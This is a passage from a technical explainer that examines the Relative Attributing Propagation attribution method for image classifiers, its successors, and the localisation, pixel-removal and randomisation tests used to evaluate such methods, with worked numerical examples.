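With 20 active units, the third unit's score is positive, although neither its contribution nor the upper unit has changed. The score changes sign once the layer has 14 active units. The boundary between red and blue therefore depends on how many units are active elsewhere in the image.

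A unit's score becomes negative when its relevance before the shift is less than the average excess per active unit. In the four-unit example, this threshold is 0.83, a quarter of the average relevance before the shift. If all upper relevances are positive and the network has no biases, the threshold can't exceed a third of that average. Units with equal relevance would then all stay positive, so RAP doesn't force a fixed share of each layer to be negative.

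But nothing in the network's computation makes this the natural threshold. It depends on how much negative contribution the layer above received, which has no obvious connection to how many units in the layer below are irrelevant. Nam, Choi and Lee (2020), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with Relative Sectional Propagation*, introduced a successor to RAP that sets the threshold differently. It doubles every unit's relevance and then subtracts the layer's average:

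$$R_i=2\hat R_i-\frac{S}{\Gamma},$$

where $\hat R_i$ is the relevance of an active unit before the shift and $S$ is the layer's total. This conserves relevance too, but units now become negative when they have less than half the average. Conservation alone therefore doesn't determine where positive relevance should end.

Another difficulty is the ranking of inactive units, which should come last by the logic of relative influence because they contributed nothing to the layer above. The shift doesn't apply to them, so their score stays at zero, above every active unit with a negative score. In the four-unit example, an inactive unit would rank above the one that contributed 0.2. Nam and colleagues don't explain why they shift only active units. They say they subtract the same amount from each active unit because different feature maps are active in different places, and they did not want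 to lose the important parts of any one map.

The exemption for inactive units also affects how different backgrounds look. When Nam and colleagues display an intermediate layer of VGG-16, they add up the relevance of all the feature maps at each position. The shift subtracts the same amount from each active unit, so it lowers the total ten times as much at a position on a gravel path where 200 feature maps are weakly active as at a position on a plain wall where only 20 are. Textured background should therefore look bluer than plain background, even if the network made equally little use of both.

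Within one layer, the shift doesn't change the order of the active units, because it subtracts the same amount from all of them. It can change the order in the layers below. Suppose four upper units have relevances of 5, 1, 1 and 1, and all the contributions are positive. One lower unit supplies half of the first unit's input, and another supplies all the input of the remaining three. Without the shift, the two lower units receive 2.5 and 3. A shift of 0.5 reduces the upper relevances to 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so the lower units receive 2.25 and 1.5, and their order is reversed.

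The shift favours units that feed a few important units over those that feed many unimportant ones, and this preference accumulates from layer to layer. This probably helps explain why RAP's positive relevance concentrates on the main object, where a few units in the upper layers are very active. The maps of VGG-16's intermediate layers are consistent with this, since the positive and negative areas change gradually from the classifier to the image. The colours also become paler, because the feature maps get larger below each max-pooling layer and the relevance spreads over more units.

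### From the first layer to the pixels

For the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, RAP uses a rule that is common in methods derived from LRP. With $l$ and $h$ for the lowest and highest pixel values,

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}-l\,w_{ij}^+-h\,w_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}\big(x_{i'}w_{i'j}-l\,w_{i'j}^+-h\,w_{i'j}^-\big)}\,R_j.$$

Pixels need a separate rule because their values can be negative once the mean colour has been subtracted, whereas activations after a ReLU can't. The numerator simplifies to $w_{ij}(x_i-l)$ for a positive weight and $|w_{ij}|(h-x_i)$ for a negative one. Because neither can be negative and this step has no uniform shift, each first-layer unit distributes its relevance among the pixels in its window without changing the sign. A pixel is therefore blue only if the first-layer units above it had negative relevance on balance.

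Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, and two pixels with the value 0.5 have weights of 2 and −2. The numerators are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the first-layer unit has a relevance of 8, the pixels get 6 and 2. If its relevance is −8, they get −6 and −2. The first pixel contributes 1 to the unit's activation and the second contributes −1, but in both cases the two pixels get relevance of the same sign.

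The limits $l$ and $h$ can come from the range of allowed pixel values or from the image itself. Nam and colleagues use the input image's minimum and maximum. LRP code from Zilliz (2022), a database company, does the same, taking the lowest and highest values across all three colour channels. With this choice, one bright speck can change the scores of distant pixels. If a speck with the value 2 appears elsewhere in the example image, $h$ rises from 1 to 2 and the second numerator from 1 to 3. The two pixels then get 4 each instead of 6 and 2, even if the first-layer unit's relevance hasn't changed.

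### Maps for different classes

Because RAP discards signs in the penultimate layer, it can produce the same map for two different classes. Suppose the three contributions are 5, −3 and 2 for "dog" and 5, 3 and −2 for "cat". The second unit is then evidence against "dog" but for "cat", and the logits are 4 and 6. After normalisation, the relevances are 2, 1.2 and 0.8 for "dog" and 3, 1.8 and 1.2 for "cat". Each unit's relevance is 1.5 times as large for "cat", and every later step preserves these proportions, so the two maps differ only in scale.

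Real classes rarely match this closely, but RAP's maps for different classes still look alike. In their paper on RAP's successor, Nam and colleagues acknowledge that RAP does not distinguish between the classes a network predicts for the same image. They suggest that the same strongly active units get most of the relevance whichever class is being explained, because the networks learn to recognise several objects at once instead of treating them as competing classes. They also see hardly any difference between classes in maps from LRP and Guided Backprop.

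The successor, Relative Sectional Propagation, compares classes before it passes relevance back through the convolutional layers. For a photograph of a person on a horse, it computes a map for each of the two classes at the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does, but keeps the feature maps separate. It then subtracts the person's map from the horse's. Relevance for the horse starts out positive on the horse and negative on the rider, so a strongly negative score can now indicate evidence for the other class.

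Software can hide RAP's limited sensitivity to the class. The *RAP* implementation in OpenXAIProject's toolkit of attribution methods accepts a target class but ignores it and always explains the class with the highest output. If a user requests the map for "cat" when the highest output is for "dog", they get the map for "dog". The implementation also starts with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit, which should affect only the map's scale.

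Before displaying a map, the toolkit divides the positive scores by the largest positive score and the negative scores by the absolute value of the most negative one. If the scores run from −0.1 to 5, it shows −0.1 in the deepest blue and 5 in the deepest red. The background can therefore look strongly negative even when the shift has moved it only slightly below zero.

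## How RAP was tested and what the results show

Nam and colleagues compared RAP with seven other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50: the gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, pattern attribution, LRP-α1β0 and LRP-α2β1. They did not include Grad-CAM, which is usually good at locating objects.

The researchers first judged the maps by eye. They looked for maps that were red on the object and blue on the background, because RAP's negative scores are meant to mark the parts of a picture that are irrelevant to the prediction. They went through every validation image in ImageNet and Pascal VOC 2012 and reported that most of RAP's maps looked satisfactory. Two of their three numerical tests apply the same standard using labelled boxes and outlines, and the third removes pixels.

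### Relevance inside and outside the box

The outside-inside ratio, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2016, divides the average relevance outside an object's bounding box by the average relevance inside it. A lower ratio is better. The original version uses only positive relevance. Nam and colleagues extended it to reward negative relevance outside the box and penalise it inside. With $R^+$ for positive relevance and $|R^-|$ for the size of negative relevance, their ratio is

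$$\mu=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{out}}(R^+)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{in}}(|R^-|)}{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{in}}(R^+)+\operatorname{mean}_{\text{out}}(|R^-|)}.$$

The published formula has no absolute value signs, so negative relevance on the background would shrink the denominator and worsen the score, the opposite of what the paper describes.

| Method | VGG-16, all relevance | VGG-16, positive only | ResNet-50, all relevance | ResNet-50, positive only |
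|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.252 | 0.341 | 0.164 | 0.166 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 0.616 | 0.524 | 0.302 | 0.299 |
| LRP-α1β0 | – | 0.474 | – | 0.429 |
| Pattern attribution | – | 0.415 | – | – |
| Guided Backprop | 1.069 | 0.427 | 1.035 | 0.296 |
| Gradient | – | 0.619 | – | 0.597 |
| Input times gradient | 0.989 | 0.691 | 0.996 | 0.689 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.230 | 0.827 | 1.195 | 0.698 |

RAP did best in every column, but its lead on VGG-16 is much smaller when only positive relevance counts. The extended ratio puts most signed methods at a disadvantage because it is based on what a negative score means in RAP. In a map from input times gradient, a negative score marks evidence against the class, and that evidence can easily lie on the object, as when a dog's ears look like those of another breed.

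Suppose a map has an average positive relevance of 10 and an average negative relevance of 8 inside the box, and 1 of each outside. The positive-only ratio is 1/10 = 0.1, which is excellent. The extended ratio is (1 + 8)/(10 + 1) = 0.82. If positive and negative relevance were equal within each region, the extended ratio would be exactly 1, however tightly the map concentrated on the object. This probably explains why input times gradient scores so close to 1 on both networks.

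Even the positive-only version can favour RAP, because subtracting a constant from a map changes the ratio without changing how the pixels rank. Suppose half the pixels in the box have a relevance of 6 and half have 2, while half of those outside have 3 and half have 1. The average is 4 inside and 2 outside, so the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. After subtracting 2 from every pixel, the average positive relevance is 2 inside and 0.5 outside, so the positive-only ratio falls to 0.25. The extended ratio falls to 0.5/(2 + 0.5) = 0.2.

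RAP's uniform shift makes a similar subtraction, but in the layers above the pixels, where it can also change the ranking. LRP-α1β0 has no such shift. Nam and colleagues do not report subtracting a constant from the LRP-α1β0 maps, which would have shown how much of RAP's lead remained.

### Overlap with the object's outline

For the segmentation test, Nam and colleagues turned each map into a mask by marking the pixels above a threshold. The threshold was zero for maps with both positive and negative relevance, and the map's mean for maps with only positive relevance. They compared these masks with hand-labelled ones for 4,276 ImageNet photographs and 1,449 from Pascal VOC. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree. Intersection over union is the area in both masks divided by the area in at least one of them, and mIoU is its average.

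| Method | ImageNet, pixel accuracy | ImageNet, mIoU | Pascal VOC, pixel accuracy | Pascal VOC, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 79.23 | 62.23 | 73.91 | 55.60 |
| Pattern attribution | 76.84 | 58.05 | – | – |
| LRP-α1β0 | 75.40 | 55.78 | 70.86 | 49.82 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 72.95 | 50.86 | 69.43 | 46.85 |
| Guided Backprop | 71.98 | 49.87 | 66.92 | 43.63 |
| Gradient | 70.01 | 49.30 | 68.14 | 46.07 |
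| Integrated Gradients | 66.52 | 45.90 | 52.38 | 34.39 |
| Input times gradient | 66.38 | 44.01 | 50.01 | 31.69 |

Pixel accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. If an object covers a quarter of a photograph, an empty mask is 75% accurate. Tossing a coin for each pixel gives about 50%, which is what input times gradient scored on Pascal VOC.

RAP also scores highest on mIoU, and the uniform shift is unlikely to be the whole reason. Nam and colleagues write that the results were stable with other thresholds, including the median and various percentiles. A percentile threshold depends only on the order of the pixels, so subtracting a constant from the finished map would not change the result. RAP seems to rank more of the object above the background than the other methods do.

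RAP is good at finding objects. Nam and colleagues compare its ImageNet mIoU of 62.23 with the scores of programs built or trained to outline objects, which range from 57.30 to 64.22. RAP ranks second of five, despite having no training on outlines or boxes. But the highest-scoring program does not use the classifier that RAP explains, so the comparison does not test faithfulness.

The scores also depend on the set-up. In their paper on Relative Sectional Propagation, RAP's successor, Nam and colleagues report an mIoU of 59.46 for RAP on the same 4,276 photographs, 2.8 points lower than in the earlier evaluation. The earlier evaluation used the Keras software library and the later one used a network from PyTorch, another library, which may explain the difference. Relative Sectional Propagation scored 60.81, above RAP's new score but below its original one, so the two papers together do not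 establish which method overlaps better with the masks.

### Removing the lowest-ranked pixels

For the removal test, Nam and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. At each step they set the 100 lowest-ranked pixels to zero and measured the network's accuracy, until they had removed 4,000 pixels, about 8% of a 224 by 224 image. This is LeRF with zero as the only replacement value. The plotted curves show that accuracy fell quickly for the other methods that assign negative relevance, but hardly changed for RAP on either network.

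The four-unit example, with contributions of 6, 1.8, 0.2 and −4, helps explain why this kind of test suits RAP. Removing the unit that RAP ranks lowest changes the sum only from 4 to 3.8, while removing the unit that LRP-α2β1 ranks lowest changes it to 8. A test that gives better scores when the output stays the same therefore favours RAP, even though LRP correctly identified the −4 unit as counting against the result.

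Nam and colleagues measured accuracy, however, and a higher score for the correct class doesn't make a network misclassify an image. If pixels acted as independently as the units in this example, removing the most negative pixels in LRP's maps would not lower accuracy. Accuracy fell, so removing those pixels must also have done other damage.

The location of the removed pixels is a likely cause. LRP tends to put positive and negative relevance on the same parts of the object, so its most negative pixels lie among its most positive ones. Setting thousands of these negative pixels to zero leaves holes and sharp edges throughout the object. RAP's lowest-ranked pixels lie mostly in the background, so the same test leaves the object nearly whole. Nam and colleagues note that removing pixels can distort an object's shape and that scattered removed pixels can act like an attack on the network.

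The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that both networks could do without the 8% of pixels that RAP ranked lowest. We cannot tell from it whether RAP ranked the rest correctly. A hand-drawn map that ranked the whole object above the whole background would probably do about as well.

A better comparison would also have ranked pixels by absolute value for the competing methods that give signed scores, so that pixels with scores near zero were removed first. Those methods treat such pixels as unimportant, which makes them the closest equivalent to the negative pixels in a RAP map. The test instead removed pixels that RAP marks as irrelevant, but for the competing methods it removed pixels marked as strong evidence against the class.

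### The argument for mapping influence

The main text of the RAP paper has no MoRF results. Nam and Lee, who co-wrote that paper, later explained in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation* (2022) why they distrust tests that remove the highest-ranked pixels. Their example is a photograph of a guenon, a kind of monkey, that VGG-16 classifies correctly. RAP's top 4,000 pixels cluster in the middle of the face, and erasing them did not change the predicted class. Erasing LRP's top 4,000 pixels changed the prediction to "stingray", and erasing random pixels changed it to "shower cap".

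Removing the random pixels had a larger effect than removing RAP's pixels, even though the random pixels did not explain the network's decision. Nam and Lee conclude that networks are more vulnerable to scattered damage than to the loss of one solid area. They also found that an erased area can look like part of another object. In one case, erasing part of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, led the network to classify it as a grey owl.

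The objection to MoRF is sound and matches what other researchers found with random removal. But the network still recognised the guenon without the pixels that RAP ranked highest. The rest of the head may have been enough, in which case the face could still have been part of the evidence. The example therefore neither supports RAP's ranking nor shows that RAP was wrong about the face.

The objection also weakens RAP's LeRF result. If removing scattered pixels makes LRP's top pixels look too important under MoRF, it should do the same for LRP's bottom pixels under LeRF. RAP's curve may then be nearly flat partly because its lowest-ranked pixels cluster together.

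The argument for mapping influence doesn't depend on these tests. Nam and Lee repeat the RAP paper's reasoning about highly active units and add that a useful map should separate the main object from the background, differ between classes and show the important features in detail. A viewer can't get any of this from a jumble of red and blue dots.

The usefulness of such a map depends on the user's purpose. Nam and Lee mention weakly supervised segmentation, which means training a program to outline objects using only image labels. An attribution map provides a first guess at each object's location, so separating object from background matters more than knowing whether each pixel raised or lowered the logit. Someone investigating why a network almost predicted another class needs to know the direction of each pixel's effect, which RAP discards.

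Nam and Lee also concede that the parts of an object are unlikely to affect the decision equally, which is a good reason not to treat RAP's segmentation results as a measure of explanation quality.

### Relative Sectional Propagation

Relative Sectional Propagation keeps RAP's idea of influence but first subtracts the map for a competing class, such as a rider, from the map for the target class, such as a horse, to separate the two. Nam and colleagues found that this was not enough, because some feature maps still had positive relevance on the competing object. The method favors strongly active units, so propagating back toward the input could amplify this positive relevance until it cancelled the negative relevance.

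They therefore added a step called purging. At each position, the method adds up the relevance across all feature maps and zeroes any unit whose sign differs from the total's. If three feature maps have relevances of −5, 2 and −1 at a position on the rider, the total is −4, so the 2 becomes zero. Purging makes the attribution maps cleaner, but it removes disagreement between feature maps, which could be part of the network's computation.

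They scored the new method mainly by localisation. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-ranked pixel falls on the labelled object. Nam and Lee later ran the same test with the same networks, adding their own method and attribution-guided factorization (AGF), which Gur, Ali and Wolf published in 2021. Gur and Wolf are also authors of the RAP paper. The table gives the proportion of hits when the researchers explained every labelled class in each image:

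| Method | Pascal VOC, VGG-16 | Pascal VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.866 | 0.903 | 0.542 | 0.573 |
| Relative Sectional Propagation | 0.849 | 0.859 | 0.540 | 0.558 |
| AGF | 0.824 | 0.645 | 0.492 | 0.395 |
| Gradient hedging | 0.878 | 0.897 | 0.553 | 0.578 |

COCO is a large collection of photographs that often contain several objects. In the original comparison, Relative Sectional Propagation beat the other methods that pass scores back to the first layer, but not Grad-CAM. Nam and colleagues treat Grad-CAM separately because its maps lack fine detail, which is a real limitation but not one the pointing game tests. Nam and colleagues also tried subtracting all other classes instead of only those in the prediction. On Pascal VOC, this raised the hit rate on ResNet-50 from 0.859 to 0.891 but lowered it on VGG-16 from 0.849 to 0.785.

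RAP and ordinary LRP are missing from the table because Nam and Lee excluded methods that give nearly the same map for every class.

On the ImageNet masks, refinement with a conditional random field raised the mIoU of Relative Sectional Propagation from 60.81 to 64.51, just above the score of the best object-outlining program. This step adjusts a mask so that neighbouring pixels of similar colour get the same label, using the photograph and the finished map but not the classifier. The 3.7-point gain therefore comes from better outlines and adds no information about what the network used.

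### Gradient hedging

Nam and Lee made larger changes in 2022. They argue that users learn little from conservation of the logit, because most propagation rules only divide up whatever amount they receive. Doubling the logit doubles every score, and reversing its sign reverses the sign of every score, but neither changes their relative sizes.

Their method starts from a signed version of the Grad-CAM map. Before each step, it rescales the positive and negative relevances to equal totals and then multiplies the positive ones by a number $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. With $\gamma=1$, the two sides stay balanced. For example, if the positive relevances are 6 and 2 and the negative ones are −1 and −1, their sizes add up to 10, so each side is scaled to a total of 10. The positives become 7.5 and 2.5, and the negatives each become −5. Strengthening the negative side confines positive relevance to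 a smaller area. On Pascal VOC with VGG-16, about an eighth of each map was positive, compared with about 70% for Grad-CAM.

RAP leaves inactive units at zero relevance, but Nam and Lee also give these units negative relevance, reasoning that a unit that passed nothing upwards was irrelevant to the decision. They give active units some positive relevance that doesn't depend on how strongly the units fired, so that edges and watermarks in the early layers receive less relevance.

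An experiment with parts of the method switched off gives the clearest evidence about the uniform shift, which RAP introduced. These are the percentages of hits in the pointing game, with $\gamma=2$:

| Parts of the method in use | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic propagation | 83.9 | 85.6 |
| Basic propagation and uniform shift | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Basic propagation and both changes for active and inactive units | 83.3 | 86.4 |
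| Everything | 87.2 | 88.5 |

The pointing game score depends only on which pixel ranks highest. A shift that only recoloured the finished map could not affect the score, so applying the shift in each layer must have changed which pixels ranked highest, moving them towards the labelled objects. The changes for active and inactive units made no difference to the full method's score over all images, but they raised its score on a difficult subset by 1.6 points on VGG-16 and 0.2 on ResNet-50. This method's shift subtracts a fixed total in each layer, whereas RAP's total depends on the negative contributions, so the gain might be different in RAP.

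Nam and Lee also changed the outside-inside ratio. They rescale every map to run from 0 to 1 and then divide the average outside the object's mask by the average inside, so subtracting a constant from the finished map no longer affects the result. In the example where the subtraction lowered the positive-only ratio from 0.5 to 0.25, the new ratio is 1/3 both before and after.

The new version has its own bias. If a map runs from −1 to 1 but is near zero almost everywhere, most pixels become about 0.5 both inside and outside the mask, so the ratio is close to 1 even if all the strong scores lie on the object. On the ImageNet masks with VGG-16, gradient hedging scored 0.456 and AGF 0.678. AGF did better on mean average precision, another measure of overlap with the masks, with 0.598 against 0.549 for gradient hedging.

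Nam and Lee tested the maps on the network itself by inserting pixels instead of removing them. They copied the top-ranked pixels onto a blank, blurred background in steps of 1% of the image, up to 20%, and measured accuracy. Accuracy rose fastest with gradient hedging on both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This is better evidence than a hit in the pointing game, because the network has to recognise the object from the selected pixels. However, insertion probably favours maps whose top pixels cluster together, since a solid patch of a monkey's face is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels.

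### Another meaning of "relative"

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, use the word "relative" for a different idea. Their method, R-LRP, is meant to fix the epsilon rule's division by sums close to zero. It replaces that sum with the number of inputs, $M$. In a fully connected layer, the rule is

$$R_i=\frac1M\sum_j z_{ij}R_j.$$

A lower unit's relevance is relative only in that it must be compared with the relevance of other units, because the total has no fixed scale. Each contribution keeps its sign. In the four-unit example, with an upper relevance of 10, R-LRP gives 15, 4.5, 0.5 and −10, the same scores as LRP-α2β1, whereas RAP gives the last unit 2.5.

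The change matters more when several upper units are involved. In the earlier example, upper unit A receives contributions of 4, 1 and −1 and has a relevance of 8, while B receives 4, −3 and 1 and has a relevance of 2. The epsilon rule gives the lower units 12, −1 and −1. R-LRP gives them 13.3, 0.7 and −2, so the second lower unit changes from evidence against the class to weak evidence for it. The contributions to A add up to more than those to B, so A now passes down 10.7 instead of 8, and B passes down 1.3 instead of 2.

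Nyiri and Gibaru say that R-LRP conserves relevance up to a factor. This is much weaker than ordinary conservation, because the factor can differ from image to image and individual units don't pass on the same amount of relevance they receive.

In a fully connected ReLU network, input times gradient multiplies a pixel's value by the weights along each path to the output, then adds up the paths. When applied down to the pixels, R-LRP also multiplies each path by the activations of all the units it passes through. Like RAP, it therefore gives more weight to strongly active units, but it lets positive and negative paths cancel.

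Nyiri and Gibaru tested R-LRP by keeping only the top-ranked part of each image and setting the rest to black. They first used photographs of cats and dogs, with a classifier that used the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and was 98% accurate on intact images. When they kept 15% of the input values, accuracy was 81% with R-LRP and 62% with the next best LRP rule, compared with about 50% for guessing. R-LRP also did best on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 with 2,000 synthetic images, two from each ImageNet class. On ResNet-50, they compared R-LRP only with the alpha-beta rule, because the epsilon rule caused numerical overflow and another LRP rule gave very poor maps.

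They preferred keeping pixels to removing them because the shape of a removed area can reveal the class. But the shape of the remaining pixels can also reveal it, particularly on a black background. For example, a few pixels along the strokes of a 9 still look like a 9. R-LRP's result shows that the network can recognise many images from only the pixels it ranks highest, but not that the network relied on those pixels in the original images.

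The experiments also bear on RAP's claim that the amount of influence matters more than its direction. On the cat and dog photographs, at least for the method tested, ranking pixels by absolute value produced maps that looked better to a person, with the selected pixels clustered more neatly around the animal. But when the network was given only a small percentage of the pixels, it was less accurate with this ranking than with signed scores. Nyiri and Gibaru explain that the absolute ranking includes pixels that count against the chosen class.

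Nyiri and Gibaru did not compare R-LRP with RAP, but they measured how well R-LRP's maps matched object masks for 12 classes of photographs. R-LRP located anemone fish very well, while all the methods did poorly on ice cream. Nyiri and Gibaru suggest that the network recognised some ice cream photographs by other objects in them, but they did not cover those objects to see whether the prediction changed. They treat the mask scores only as an indication of quality.

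## Tests that do not remove pixels

An attribution map can score well on the earlier tests without depending much on the network. An edge filter did well under LeRF on CIFAR-10, and any map that covers the main object gets a good localisation score. To check this dependence, researchers can change the weights or the class instead of the image and see whether the map changes. They can also build a task where they know which parts of the image could have affected the output.

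### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last back to the first. At each stage they compared the new attribution map with the original. A map that explains what the network has learned should change.

They used Inception v3, which they randomised in 17 steps, and smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Guided Backprop map by a Grad-CAM map, hardly changed.

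For Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, the rank correlation between the old and new signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The maps stayed similar when compared by absolute value, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several randomization steps.

Multiplying by the input can keep the rank correlation between absolute attributions high after the weights are randomised, because black pixels score zero whatever the weights are. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and randomising the weights changes the gradient from (3, −1, 2, −1) to (−2, 4, −1, 3). Input times gradient then changes from (0, 0, 2, −1) to (0, 0, −1, 3). The rank correlation is −1 with signs but 0.78 with absolute values.

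Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backprop still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero, although the network had learned nothing general about zeros.

Even a random convolutional layer can produce a sensible-looking map. In a network with one such layer, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is the same across a plain wall and changes at an edge, so the map outlines objects even though the network hasn't been trained.

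Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the original code that kept Guided Backprop's maps identical when the early layers were random. The main finding still held, because in their own tests on VGG-16 the maps did not change when the last layer was random. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still used Guided Backprop as their example of a method that fails such checks.

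### Problems with weight randomisation

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with a removal test on ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The removal test replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. On this test, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, but they did worse than those three methods on the randomisation test.

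Binder and colleagues blame the randomisation test, partly because noise improves its scores. Researchers often compare the two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works on small patches. For patches $a$ and $b$ from the same place in the two maps, it multiplies a comparison of their average values by

$$\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(a,b)+c}{\operatorname{var}(a)+\operatorname{var}(b)+c},$$

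where $c$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. A method that ignored the network and drew random numbers would therefore get an excellent score. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage over smoother maps.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score before and after randomisation. In networks with shortcuts, activations can bypass the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and LRP's maps hardly changed.

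Strongly active units also tend to stay important. Suppose one unit is five times as active as another, and both receive random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the stronger unit's contribution is positive, the weaker unit's contribution will match or exceed it with a probability of

$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan 5\approx 0.06.$$

A map that follows strong activations should look similar before and after the network's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

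The argument about noise is convincing, even though most of its authors also helped to develop LRP. Their removal test is weaker evidence in Guided Backprop's favour, because blurring changes a patch most where it has sharp edges or fine texture, and Guided Backprop's maps follow edges. Comparing it with an edge filter would have shown how much this helped Guided Backprop.

The result of a randomisation test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object, and their maps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. The paper found no reason in these tests to prefer one method to the other. When a picture has only one object, a map can stay on that object whether or not the method responds to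 what the network has learned.

### Asking about another class

If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". Sixt and colleagues found that on VGG-16, LRP-α1β0 gave almost the same map for both classes. They trace this to the rule, which passes relevance down only through positive contributions.

Suppose two lower units contribute 7 and 3 to one upper unit, and 4 and 6 to another. LRP-α1β0 splits the first upper unit's relevance 70 to 30 and the second's 40 to 60. One class starts with all its relevance on the first upper unit, and another class starts with all its relevance on the second. If every layer divides relevance in the same way, this happens:

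| Layers passed | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.575, 0.425 | 0.567, 0.433 |

Each layer averages the two starting points together and shrinks the gap between the classes by 70%, so both maps approach the same split of 4/7 and 3/7.

In general, each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix $C$ whose columns are all multiples of one another. It can then be written as $C=c\,\gamma^{\top}$, and for any starting relevance $v$,

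$$Cv=c\,(\gamma^{\top}v).$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so the choice of class can change only the scale or sign of the map. Software usually rescales maps before displaying them. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutional layers mix relevance only between neighbouring positions, so convergence across the whole image is slower.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by starting from two random sets of relevance scores at the top of the network and passing both down. They then computed the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional. They used 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network trained on CIFAR-10.

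The similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every method with a modified backward rule, including LRP-α2β1, Guided Backprop and pattern attribution. Convergence was weaker for LRP with $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$ on VGG-16. The epsilon rule and DeepLIFT did not converge. Six layers were enough for LRP-α1β0 to converge on the small network, where its median similarity was above 0.999999.

They also compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The structural similarity was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

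DeepLIFT provides the best evidence for the explanation. It also treats positive and negative contributions separately, but lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as it propagates them back through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, as their theory predicted.

A common remedy is to use the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and a rule such as LRP-α1β0 only in the convolutional ones. With this remedy, the upper layers affected the maps on VGG-16, but only by making whole areas brighter or darker. The fine detail within each area stayed the same. On ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the maps still converged across the whole image.

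Localisation scores can easily miss this problem because most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that highlights that object for every class will look right. Removal tests have the same weakness when they use maps for only the predicted class. Sixt and colleagues add that ROAR did not separate the two groups of methods, since Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop both did worse than a random ordering of pixels.

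In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) suggest that demands for class sensitivity may go too far. An ImageNet classifier detects all the useful features in a picture, whatever the class, and separates the classes only in its last layer, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. This is a fair reason to expect some similarity, but it doesn't justify a rule that gives nearly the same map even when the relevance at the top is random. Such a rule would give similar maps even if two classes relied on different units.

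*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) proposes another interpretation, in which these maps represent the input information that the network uses, not a score for each pixel. If so, comparing two pixels' values in a map would be a mistake, and removal tests, which rely on that comparison, would suit these maps badly.

### What RAP's formulas suggest

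Sixt and colleagues list RAP among the methods they did not test. Adebayo and colleagues ran their experiments before RAP was introduced, and the grid and bird experiments described below do not include it. Its formulas still suggest how it might behave.

RAP's step through the middle layers also has a matrix form. Let $p_{ij}\ge 0$ be the share of upper unit $j$'s relevance that lower unit $i$ receives before the uniform shift, and let $q_j$ be the negative part of unit $j$'s contributions as a fraction of their absolute total. For an active unit, one full step is

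$$R_i=\sum_j\Big(p_{ij}-\frac{q_j}{\Gamma}\Big)R_j,$$

where $\Gamma$ is again the number of active units in the lower layer. Without the shift, this would be another chain of matrices without negative entries. The shift can make some entries negative, so the proof doesn't apply directly. But the shift subtracts the same amount from every active unit in a layer, which does little to keep two classes apart.

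Suppose two lower units contribute 2 and −1 to one upper unit, and −1 and 2 to a second upper unit. Attribution for one class starts at the first upper unit, and attribution for another class starts at the second.

| Rule | Relevance for class 1 | Relevance for class 2 | Gap on the first unit |
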